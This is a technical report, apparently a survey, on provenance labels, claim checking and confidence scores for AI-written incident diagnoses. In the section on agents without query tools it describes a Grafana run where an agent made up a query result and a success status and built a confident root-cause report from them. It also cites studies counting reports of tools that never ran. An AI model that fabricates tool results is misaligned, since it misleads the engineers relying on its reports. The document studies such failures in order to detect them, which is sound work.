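All of this assumes that the label stays with the statement, which it often won't. When an engineer copies a sentence from an incident tool into a chat, the record of where it came from and who checked it usually isn't copied too. Exporting a report to another company's document editor can also remove that record, because the editor may have nowhere to store a verification state.

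Writing the state into the sentence ("Unchecked: the deployment caused the failures") keeps the label with the text when it is copied, but a model that paraphrases the text could drop the label as easily as it drops a hedge. Paraphrase can also put a "confirmed" label on a claim that nobody has checked. If a model rewrites the confirmed statement "errors rose after the deployment" as "the deployment raised errors", software that matches similar sentences might carry the label over to the new claim.

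The origin of a text is hard to state when a model and a person both wrote it. Google's analysts left some of the model's drafts almost untouched and deleted others entirely. The label "AI-generated" fits the lightly edited drafts but would be wrong for any text written to replace a deleted one. A record of each revision and its author would cover both cases.

If a model drafts every field of every report, a badge marking AI-generated text appears on all of them and doesn't help readers tell sound claims from false ones. Labelling only some statements can also mislead readers. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an "implied truth effect", in which items without a warning gain credibility because others have one, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Human statements therefore need a verification state too, because if only generated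 statements are marked "unchecked", an engineer's unlabelled hunch may look like a finding.

People also have a reason to remove labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost some of their audience's trust, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. An engineer who has carefully checked a generated paragraph may well prefer to delete its label.

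### Datadog's AI variables

Datadog's templates clearly identify AI-generated text, but its origin can become less clear as a document is finished. A template variable is a placeholder that the software replaces with information from the incident. Datadog's *Incident Variables Reference* lists ten that a model fills in, four for notifications and six for postmortems, and all ten have "ai" in their names. The names let someone writing a template distinguish `incident.customer_impact`, which inserts the impact recorded in the incident, from `incident.ai_customer_impact`, which inserts a model's description of it.

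According to Datadog's *Templates*, a person generating a postmortem can accept, edit or reject each AI-suggested value before saving. The accepted text then replaces the variable, so the "ai" in the variable's name disappears too. The documentation doesn't describe any mark in the finished document showing which sections a model wrote, or any record of who accepted which suggestion.

In their 2024 account of building a feature that drafts incident reports, Datadog's engineers describe making generated text look different from human text and adding citations to specific Slack messages. But they describe these as features of drafts, so the styling and citations help the author more than the people who read the report three months later.

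Datadog postmortems can be exported to Confluence, Google Drive or Notion instead of Datadog's own notebooks, but the self-updating card that shows the report's status and owner inside the document works only in the notebooks. A colleague who opens a draft in Confluence won't have that card to show that it is still a draft.

The notification variables may be riskier because they can fill in a message's contributing factors, and Datadog lets automatic rules send messages from templates. Datadog describes the accept-or-reject step for postmortems but not for notifications.

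Meeting summaries come closest to having a verification state. A user can approve, edit or reject one, and Datadog records the name of anyone who approves or edits it. Users cannot approve a summary after it has been edited, because the edited version takes precedence. Rejecting a summary removes it from the timeline for everyone and hides it in the connected chat channels. This stops people from reusing it, but it also prevents later readers from learning that someone found the claim false.

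Section headings can serve as a crude label for AI-generated text. Datadog requires a heading before every AI variable in a postmortem, and the team chooses the wording. A heading such as "Customer impact (model draft, unchecked)" is ordinary text, so it should remain when the postmortem is exported, but someone has to remember to change it after the check.

### Whether labels change what people believe

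Most experiments on AI labels show ordinary readers a label that states where the text came from. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first, each person saw 16 news headlines, half of them true, and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a label saying that a headline was false lowered them by 9.33 points.

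The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike, even when a person had written them. Such a label makes readers more sceptical without helping them tell true from false. If responders doubt a correct diagnosis during an incident, the outage continues while they look for another cause.

In the second experiment, participants doubted labelled headlines when they got no explanation of the label, or when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. They did not doubt the headlines when they learned that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. A label such as "Drafted by a model, checked by Tom" may therefore avoid some of the distrust that "AI-generated" causes.

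In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of origin label that laws such as the EU's AI Act require. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message arguing for a policy and attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human expert or to nobody. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The messages raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and this effect was almost the same with the AI label as without any label (a difference of 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). The AI label didn't significantly change how accurate people judged the message to be either.

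These results can be reconciled. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of three points, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Altay and Gilardi found. Both studies suggest that a label stating only a text's origin has little effect.

Disclosing AI involvement may even do harm. The Debrief, a news site, reported on an experiment in which more than 400 people judged scientific information. They found correct information less credible and misinformation more credible when AI involvement was disclosed.

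### Whether labels change checking and accuracy

In operations, whether people look harder and catch more errors matters more than what they believe. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others.

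Reviewers spent longer on the marked passages. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on the most complex one. But the length of their eye movements, which indicates whether someone is reading closely or skimming, did not change. Many said they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but the data showed only that they had looked at it for longer. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many reviewers found them.

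The label included the prompt, and 14 of the 32 reviewers said they had used the prompt. Some treated it as documentation, while others compared the code with it to see whether the tool had done what it was asked to do. This supports including the prompt in an incident label, so that readers can check the output against it.

An older study did measure performance. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three programs with faulty code from GitHub Copilot and told half the participants where the code came from. The informed group did better at finding and repairing the faults, searched more and reported a higher mental workload. But every program was faulty, so extra suspicion could only help. In real work, it also makes reviewers spend more time on text that is correct.

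Showing readers evidence seems more promising than showing them a badge. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 81 people true and fabricated summaries. Without any signal, participants rated the fabricated summaries about as highly as the true ones (6.28 against 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance). When a display showed how densely the text was filled with verified claims, they rated true summaries 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones. That gap was almost twice the typical variation (d = 1.82), a very large effect.

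However, the researchers set the display by hand so that it was always right. When they tested the automatic version on 200 generated answers, it detected false ones with an AUC of 0.535. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. People apparently trust such a display, so a wrong "verified" mark is dangerous.

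A Microsoft trial provides the closest evidence on operations staff, although it did not test labels themselves. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 professional security analysts to each sort 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and knew that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Bono planted some errors in the agent's verdicts. This group missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for a control group without the agent.

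The agent also helped the same analysts with harmless emails. They correctly passed 86% of those it had cleared, against 65% in the control group. The two groups saw the emails in a different order, and no group saw the verdicts without knowing that they came from AI, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of knowing their origin. But the analysts still accepted mistakes by the agent even though they knew that its verdicts came from AI and roughly how often they were wrong.

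Only Bono's trial included operations staff in any number:

| Study | Participants | Operations staff | Measured whether people caught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | 4,976 members of the public | None | Only through ratings of true and false headlines |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 members of the public | None | No |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 software practitioners | One DevOps engineer and one security engineer | No |
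| Tang and colleagues | 28 people from a university community | None | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 81 readers of short summaries | None reported | Through ratings of true and fabricated summaries |
| Bono | 167 security analysts | All | Yes, but with verdicts instead of labels |

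## Checking generated claims against logs, metrics and traces

An evidence link shows where to look, but someone still has to check whether the evidence supports the statement. Software is good at checking claims about what happened and when, because a query can settle them, but it is much worse at checking claims about causes.

### From a sentence to a verdict

A claim checker works through a generated text in five steps:

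1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Find the record that each claim cites, such as a log line or a query result.
3. Rerun the query over the period that the claim covers.
4. Test whether the result supports the claim.
5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, and store the result as its verification state.

Models are good at splitting text into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split out of longer answers. One claim misstated the original, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. A claim such as "It began at 14:10" can't be checked unless it's clear what "it" refers to.

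The splitting step should copy the original words. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) requires this because a paraphrase might correct a mistake, and the checker would then pass a claim that the original text never made. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that such changes can make an inaccurate text score well. For example, the sentence "Payments have been failing since 14:10 because of the 14:05 deployment" contains two times and a cause. If the times are right but the cause is wrong, a split that drops "because of" leaves only true claims.

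Rerunning a query catches mistakes that checking the source might miss. In a demonstration by Elastic, an agent reported a failure rate of about 38% because it had divided 2,043 failures by 5,331 successes. Dividing by all 7,374 requests gives the correct rate, about 28%. Both counts were genuine, so a link to them would have appeared to support the claim.

The checker should run soon after the incident and save what it finds. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a diagnostic agent for large-scale infrastructure, warns that telemetry may expire and that tools and permissions may change. A query that worked during the incident may return nothing a month later.

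Step 4 needs precise conditions. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) lists 661 pieces of evidence that an agent should find across its test incidents, and 99.5% of them include a number, a unit and a comparison such as "greater than". An agent has to match the condition, not just mention the right metric.

Some checkers use more than three verdicts. *CompareDR* (2026), which evaluates AI-written research reports, adds "partial" for a source that supports only one component of a claim. The "undecided" verdict matters more in operations, where the data may not contain the answer. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) separates wrong diagnoses in which the model missed a signal from those in which no available source contained one. In the second case, "undecided" is the only verdict a checker can give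 without guessing.

### Checking the payment failure

Suppose the checker runs at 14:22 with the same access as the model, so it cannot read the connection logs:

| Claim | What the checker queries | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors began after the deployment | Deployment record; failed payments per minute | Deployment at 14:05, first errors at 14:10 | Supported |
| All payments have failed since 14:10 | Share of payments that failed, 14:10 to 14:22 | 93% | Contradicted |
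| The deployment caused the errors | Failure rates of the old and new versions over the same minutes | Only the new version is running | Undecided |

Checking the third claim requires comparing the new version with the old one, which isn't possible at 14:22. It becomes possible when the rollback ends at 14:42. Payments keep failing until the certificate job finishes at 14:44, so if enough customers try to pay in those two minutes, the checker will find that the old version fails too and can mark the claim as contradicted.

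Elastic demonstrated this comparison using four small services. Its engineers staged a failure in which a currency service began refusing about a third of its requests because its exchange rates were out of date. In the same minute, they released a new version of the checkout service. Elastic's default agent correctly traced the failures to the currency service, but in three runs it also made up three different explanations of how the release could have contributed.

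Elastic then gave an agent a tool that compares failure rates by version. The new version had failed on 27.2% of requests and the old one on 28.2%, with roughly 3,700 requests each, so the release had not caused the failures. This comparison was possible only because both versions were running at the same time. A team that replaces every copy of a service at once cannot make it until it rolls back.

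### The agent without query tools

A checker also needs to know whether the cited query ran. *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026), from the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, describes a case in which no query ran. A member of the company's product team was testing ways to give diagnostic agents context. By mistake, one run had no query tools, so the agent could not look at any data.

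The agent wrote that it would query metrics and logs about a rise in 401 errors, which a web service returns when a request lacks a valid login. It generated a query and then made up the reply, including a "success" status and a table of measurements. It then produced a confident, well-structured root cause analysis from the made-up data.

This was a single accidental run on an older model, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted such cases for 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. The lower bound on the share of runs that reported results from tools that had never run ranged from 0% to 42.5%, depending on the model.

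Much of the problem came from the software around the models, which let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same response, then accepted the answer without running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model called no tool. One open-weight model called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% when it used its built-in interface for tool calls. A team can prevent many of these fabrications by making the software stop the model after each tool request and wait for the real result.

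### What an evidence link should point to

The transcript of the Grafana run contained a query, a result and a status, so most readers would have accepted a link to it as evidence. The software that runs the tools must therefore record each query and its result, and evidence links must point to that record, never to the model's description of them.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, used signed receipts to record tool calls. Each time a tool runs, the software stores the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a hash of the input and output, then signs the receipt with a key that the model can't access. If an answer cites a query that has no receipt, the model made the query up, and if it mentions five results when the receipt shows three, the count is wrong.

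Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted answers, two-thirds of them with a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 82.3% of inferences presented as observations, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. These figures are only a rough guide. The six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall detection rate should match the average of their individual rates, which is 87%, but Basu reports 91%. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones.

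A receipt cannot show that the tool's data was right or that a conclusion follows from it. For example, both records behind the deployment theory would have valid receipts. A genuine receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid citation and a valid log of an agent's steps can both come from a different claim or a different run. The paper's scheme ties the exact sentence to the passage it relies on, the version of the source and the steps that led to the sentence.

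Another approach limits what the model can make up. In *EviRCA* (2026), fixed code extracts the evidence from telemetry, and the model only chooses between possible causes, using a few read-only tools. The model never reads the raw data. This makes the evidence easier to audit, but the model has no access to anything the code misses.

### Testing a cause

Software can reject some false causes without understanding the incident. The simplest test is time order, since a cause cannot come after its effect. Riddell and colleagues include getting this order wrong in their list of failures, and comparing timestamps catches it. The deployment theory passes this test. Timestamps are less reliable over very short intervals, because clocks on different machines disagree slightly. In Elastic's demonstration, three linked errors were a millisecond apart. Each service there also records which other service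 caused its error, which gives the order without timestamps.

A second test uses the service dependency graph, a map of which services rely on which others. If a model blames the shop's search page for the payment failures, the software can look for a path on the map from search to payments and reject the claim if there is none. The map has to include shared physical resources as well as calls between services, because a busy program can slow down another on the same machine. *Beyond Fault Localization* counts both as links. The map must also come from the system, not the agent. The agents in that study drew their own graphs of how a fault had spread, without having to check the links with a query.

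The same map can also help an agent find the cause. Grafana Labs replayed one of its own incidents, in which a customer had put large blocks of data into a field that the log search indexes. The index outgrew the servers' memory, and searches slowed for everyone. The large blocks also made the customer's own searches slow and resource-intensive, so those searches looked like the cause. With the map, Claude Opus 4.8 found the real cause in 15 of 16 runs. Without it, the model found the real cause in one of 16 runs and incorrectly identified the customer's searches as the cause in ten.

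Grafana Labs chose that incident because the map should help there. In a second incident, where the answer was in a single log line, the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs with the map and seven without it. The payment failure is more like the second incident. The deployment passes the map test because it changed the payments service itself.

*PropLLM* (2026), a system for diagnosing network faults, checks each link in a generated causal chain for a physical connection, the right time order and a historical precedent. If a claim fails, the model writes a new one. Precedent is a poor test if an old report made the same mistake. Retrying until a claim passes may also produce a wrong explanation that happens to pass the checks.

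The most useful test compares the proposed cause with other possible causes. Elastic told its agent to list at least three possible causes before testing any of them, including the one an on-call engineer would suspect first. For each cause, the agent had to name an observation that would rule it out and then run a query to check for it. In the demonstration, a search service had begun to fail at the same time and had the highest failure rate, at 36.4%. The agent grouped the errors by request and found 2,043 requests with errors in the three checkout services, 1,324 with errors only in search, and none with both, so the search failures were a separate problem.

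The investigation took 72 seconds. But Elastic staged the incident and wrote the tools knowing the answer, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method works on an unfamiliar fault. In the payment example, the method would at least make the agent check what else changed at about 14:10.

### Evidence tables and blind spots

People can check a diagnosis faster if the evidence is in one place. NeuBird's *Investigation Summary*, a page of the start-up's product documentation, describes a table with three columns: what the agent observed, where the data came from and why it matters. A list of blind spots follows, covering what the agent could not fully investigate because it lacked a data source or permission. For the payment failure at 14:22, the table might look like this:

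| Data point | Source | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| New version live at 14:05 | Deployment record | A recent change to the failing service |
| Failed payments rise from 14:10 | Error-rate metric | The rise starts five minutes after the change |

**Blind spots:** payments connection logs (no permission); the card processor's logs (not connected).

An engineer who reads the last line knows what to open next. They can easily check the first two columns against the record of tool runs, but the third is the model's interpretation and can be wrong even when the rest of the row is right.

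Software could write much of the blind-spot list from failed queries and unconnected systems. The list should also include sources the agent could have opened but didn't. In the first version of the payment example, the agent never queried the log for connection errors, and an agent that overlooks a log is unlikely to report it as missing.

NeuBird's page is documentation, and it includes no measurements of whether engineers read these tables or catch more errors with them.

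### Measured accuracy

The best figures from operations measure whether agents collect the evidence for their diagnoses. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused 754 faults in two demonstration applications on a real computer cluster and saved the state of the system each time. For each fault, they listed the facts an investigator would have to establish, allowing for different routes to the same answer. They then compared this list with the benchmark software's record of each agent's tool calls.

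GPT-5 named the right cause without complete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. No model named the right cause in more than 78% of cases on the first application or 68% on the second, so at least 42% of GPT-5's correct diagnoses on each application lacked complete evidence.

*DataTrace* applied a looser standard to a related problem, diagnosing faults planted in data pipelines. Seven commercial models found the cause 48% of the time on average. In about 18% of those correct answers, the agent had inspected less than half of the expected evidence. For example, an agent could correctly blame a wrong revenue figure on out-of-date exchange rates after reading only the figure and a build log. The scoring is based on one route to each answer, so it may have marked down some sound investigations.

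Both studies used faults that researchers caused on purpose, and neither tested whether a checker can tell true sentences from false ones in an incident report. Most of the evidence on that question comes from other fields.

A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical sources in models' answers. A judge model rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it and 15.9% as citing the wrong paper. A second judge rated 10.6% as citing the wrong paper. Software that only tested whether each source existed would have passed all of them. The equivalent in incident response is a link to a real log line about a different fault.

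Citation scores vary widely between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark of research agents on which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

**Claim checkers.** *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) combined a trained claim splitter with a specialised checking model and reached a balanced accuracy of about 71% on general text. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it flags, so guessing scores 50%.

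Suppose both rates are 71% and an incident report contains nine true claims and one false one. The checker has a 71% chance of flagging the false claim, but it will also flag 2.6 true claims on average, so nearly four out of five flags would be false alarms. Phan and colleagues' matching step probably rejected some correct statements too.

Crude rules can do worse than withholding answers at random. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number not found in any tool result. By a rough scoring method, only 24% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, partly because the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as data.

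### When a model is the judge

Many checkers use a second model to judge whether the evidence supports a claim, and that model needs the recorded results. Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, for example by requesting the weather in Manchester instead of London, and compared the answers with those from unaltered runs. The change raised the measured error rate by 22 percentage points when a program checked the answers against the correct tool results, but by 2.5 points when a panel of three model judges assessed them with only a description of the task.

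People did no better with the same description. Three annotators agreed unanimously on 91 of 100 answers, but their labels differed from the program's on 18 of the 85 it could check. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of those cases, and the other two were unclear.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a system developed at Oracle for checking incident reports, although the tests used facts from Wikipedia. A model wrote 200 summaries with instructions to include at least one confident claim that went beyond the evidence. The system let 135 of them through with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 24 with Claude Opus 4.7.

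Kamelhar's system sorts claims into four groups: grounded (*G*), ungrounded (*U*), contradicted (*X*) and complementary (*K*), meaning a different view that doesn't conflict with the others. It then combines them into one score:

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

Each letter stands for the total weight of the claims in that group, and direct observations weigh more than inferences. Kamelhar set ρ to 0.5 and passed reports that scored 0.80 or above. For example, if an observation weighs 1 and an inference 0.6, a report with three grounded observations about the payment failure and an ungrounded inference that the deployment caused it scores 3 / 3.6 = 0.83 and passes. If the judge finds that the logs contradict the inference, the score rises to 3 / 3.3 = 0.91, because ρ halves the weight of contradicted claims. A checker should therefore show a verdict for each claim, since a report can pass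 even when its most important claim is ungrounded or contradicted.

A judge may also share the writer's mistakes. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) looked at 38 cases in which AI systems said that a paper closely matched a research question. Independent checks found 26 of these claims wrong. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept nine of the 12 correct ones. This helped, but 36% of the remaining claims were still wrong, down from 68% before the check.

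Using a different model as the judge may help, though the evidence is limited. Gurram found, in a sample of only 50, that GPT-4o was slightly more lenient towards its own answers, but found no sign that judges favoured other models from the same company. Claude kept making the same mistake about Palcuie's cache, so a second copy of Claude would probably have approved it.

Telling a judge the conclusion can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* notes that a model that already has the answer can build a chain of reasoning that the evidence alone would not single out. It is safer to give the judge the telemetry and ask what failed at, for example, 14:10 before showing it the claim that a deployment caused the failure.

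## Showing how confident the system is

Automatic checks often can't confirm or rule out a proposed cause, and the on-call engineer still has to decide what to do next. Many tools therefore add a confidence display, which is a number, word or colour showing the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. NeuBird, for instance, shows a percentage on a gauge that is green for high confidence, amber for moderate and red for low. In the payment example, a gauge like this might show 90% at 14:22 beside the claim that the 14:05 deployment caused the failures.

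An engineer could reasonably take a 90% confidence score to mean that about nine in ten such diagnoses are right. That holds only if someone has checked the tool's past scores against what turned out to be true.

### Where the number comes from

The 90% could come from any of five sources:

| Source | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | What the model writes when asked how sure it is | Usually too high, and can change from run to run |
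| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured these words over others | Depends on wording and length |
| Agreement across repeated runs | How often the model reaches the same answer | Every run can make the same mistake |
| An estimator fitted to past incidents | How often similar answers were right before | New kinds of incident |
| A rule applied to the investigation record | How much evidence the agent collected | The evidence may not bear on the cause |

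The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the confidence it states can be far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested several models on exam questions with ten options. They got 16% to 29% right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Overconfidence may be worse when the model gives a number instead of answering in words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been unsure expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to pick a number.

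The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers an explanation. If that is right, an agent that settles on the deployment theory early will report high confidence in it for that reason alone. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran agents with four different models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

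Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next word or part of a word before it writes one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared three signals across five models. Token probabilities and a measure of how uncertain the model is about the meaning of its answer both separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence expressed in the text. But token probability is split between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "the certificate expired" and "an out-of-date certificate". Longer answers also tend to look less probable, and the probabilities aren't available for some commercial models.

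Comparing the answers from repeated runs by meaning avoids the problem of wording. If eight of ten investigations give the deployment as the cause, the score is 80%. However, ten runs that all lack the connection logs may all give the deployment as the cause. Ten full investigations also cost ten times as much as one.

### Calibration and its error

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a tool is calibrated, 80% of the diagnoses that it shows at 80% are right. Researchers usually measure the shortfall as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence, and weight each gap by the group's share of all answers:

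ECE = Σ (group's share of answers) × |group's accuracy − group's mean confidence|

Suppose a tool has shown 50 diagnoses with a confidence score of 90%, and 30 of them were correct. It has shown another 50 with a score of 50%, and 20 of those were correct. The first group's accuracy is 60%, a gap of 0.30 from its score, and the second group's is 40%, a gap of 0.10. Each group makes up half the diagnoses, so the error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20, which means the scores were off by 20 percentage points on average.

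A useless confidence score can easily have a perfect ECE. Half of these 100 diagnoses were right, so a tool that showed 50% on every one would have an ECE of zero, but the engineer couldn't tell which ones to trust. Two other measures help detect this problem. AUC, applied here to confidence scores, is the chance that a correct answer has a higher score than a wrong one, with ties counting half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

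| What the tool shows for the 100 diagnoses | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 50% on the other | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 50% on all of them | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% on one half, 40% on the other | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The last row shows recalibration, which replaces each score with the accuracy that such scores had in the past. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used it to cut a model's ECE from 0.618 to 0.029 on one set of factual questions. But the AUC in the table stays at 0.60, because recalibration corrects the scores without making the tool any better at separating good diagnoses from bad ones. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared more than ten methods on 347,496 recorded chains of reasoning and found that the methods that best separated right answers from wrong ones were not the best calibrated.

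Recalibration also needs many past cases. If a system gets 30 of 50 diagnoses right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 73%. The busiest of the six engineers interviewed for *ARGUS* handles about 30 incidents a month. At that rate, a team would need several months of results to check even three or four score levels.

### What a cut-off gains and loses

A tool can use its confidence score to withhold diagnoses that are probably wrong. It shows a diagnosis only if the score reaches a cut-off, and otherwise marks the investigation inconclusive. Coverage is the share of incidents that get a diagnosis.

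In the example above, showing every diagnosis gives 100% coverage and 50% accuracy. A cut-off at 90% halves the coverage but raises accuracy only to 60%. The engineers avoid 30 wrong diagnoses and lose 20 correct ones. If the score had separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones better, with 45 of the 50 correct diagnoses in the upper half, the same cut-off would have given 90% accuracy and lost only five correct diagnoses.

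The right cut-off depends on how much time a correct diagnosis saves and a wrong one wastes. If a correct diagnosis saves *S* minutes and a wrong one wastes *W*, showing it saves time on average when its chance of being right is above *W* / (*W* + *S*). The engineers interviewed for *ARGUS* estimated that its diagnoses saved 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five on routine faults. If a wrong diagnosis wastes ten minutes, the cut-off is 29% on the unfamiliar system, where a correct one saves about 25 minutes, and 77% on a routine fault, where it saves about three.

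The calculation needs a real probability, which is the best practical argument for calibration. It leaves out the harm that a wrong diagnosis does later, in reports and future investigations, and counting that harm would raise the cut-off. A team can also use a cut-off to send doubtful diagnoses to a reviewer.

### PACE-LM, an early estimator for cloud incidents

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, built a separate confidence estimator for diagnoses of cloud incidents. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. The models that they tested named the right cause in 22% to 43% of incidents, and the wrong answers usually looked plausible. The estimator sees only the text of a diagnosis, so it works with any model that writes one. It has four steps:

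1. A search finds past incidents that resemble the new one, about 15 on average, along with their known causes.
2. GPT-4 reads these and the description of the new incident, without the proposed cause. It writes several analyses and, after each one, answers yes or no several times to whether the past incidents give it enough evidence to reason about the cause. The share of yes answers is the first score.
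3. GPT-4 then reads the proposed cause as well. It analyses whether the cause is true, whether past incidents support it and whether it is detailed enough to be useful, and grades it repeatedly. The average grade is the second score.
4. An optimisation step finds the conversion from the two scores to a confidence level that gives the lowest ECE on 2,000 past incidents.

Because of the second step, the final confidence can fall even if the deployment theory earned a good grade. This can happen if the shop in the payment example has few certificate failures on record, since GPT-4 should then report that it has little evidence.

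On 3,000 other incidents, the full method had an ECE of 0.053 to 0.084, depending on which model had written the diagnoses. Without the first score, the ECE was 0.156 to 0.219. With only the second score and no optimisation, it was 0.261 to 0.459, which is worse than the invented tool's ECE above.

GPT-4 also did most of the marking, by comparing each proposed cause with the real one, so its weaknesses could have affected both the confidence scores and the marks. A check by human reviewers is more convincing. They rated 86% of GPT-4's diagnoses with confidence of 80% to 100% as clearly or very similar to the real cause, about twice GPT-4's overall rate of 43%. The evaluation did not test whether engineers make better decisions when they see the scores.

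### What came after PACE-LM

No single method seems to have replaced PACE-LM. Several newer incident tools describe the evidence behind a diagnosis instead of estimating its chance of being right. NeuBird bases its confidence percentage on the quality of the evidence and how well different data sources agree. Its documentation doesn't give figures for how often findings at a given percentage are correct.

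An early version of *ARGUS* asked the model for a confidence score, but the score varied between runs of the same test incident. The developers replaced it with a fixed rule based on the share of the agent's tool calls that succeeded and how many of three other kinds of source (runbooks, similar past incidents and background files) contributed.

| Tool calls that succeeded | No other source | One | Two or three |
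|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% or more, but not all | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

This label is repeatable, and anyone can work out where it came from. But it measures how smoothly the investigation went. In the payment example, the agent's queries for recent changes and error rates both succeed. If the agent also finds a runbook and an old incident, the wrong diagnosis gets a "Very High" label.

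The published test results show the same weakness. Under this rule, seven of the ten test incidents get "Very High" and three get "High". Raters judged two of the ten diagnoses only partly correct, and both were in the "Very High" group. Ten incidents are too few to show that the label misleads in general.

Of the six engineers, two found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One of them worried that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

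Meta's agent *Diviner* marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and links it to the observations that mark is based on. It treats a query that times out or lacks permission as providing no evidence, so if it cannot read the connection logs, it cannot use them to rule out a connection fault. These marks are similar to the verification states in a provenance label, and an engineer can act on "unresolved" without having to interpret a confidence score such as 60%.

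### Incidents that the score has not seen

A confidence figure can be well calibrated across a group of past cases and still be far off for one kind of incident. *Diviner* finds the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations overall. The rate is 55% for infrastructure, hardware and network faults but 25% for faults from experiment rollouts, in which a company tries a change on some of its users. If the tool displayed 45% on every diagnosis, the figure would be correct on average but 20 points too high for experiment faults. If the company then ran more experiments, 45% would be too high on average as well.

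*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result. The model was slightly underconfident overall, but in cases where signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression pointed in different directions, it was right in only four of nine trials, with a mean confidence of 73%. Nine trials are very few, but a model could be overconfident in the same way during an incident, because an expired certificate and a bad deployment can produce much the same graph.

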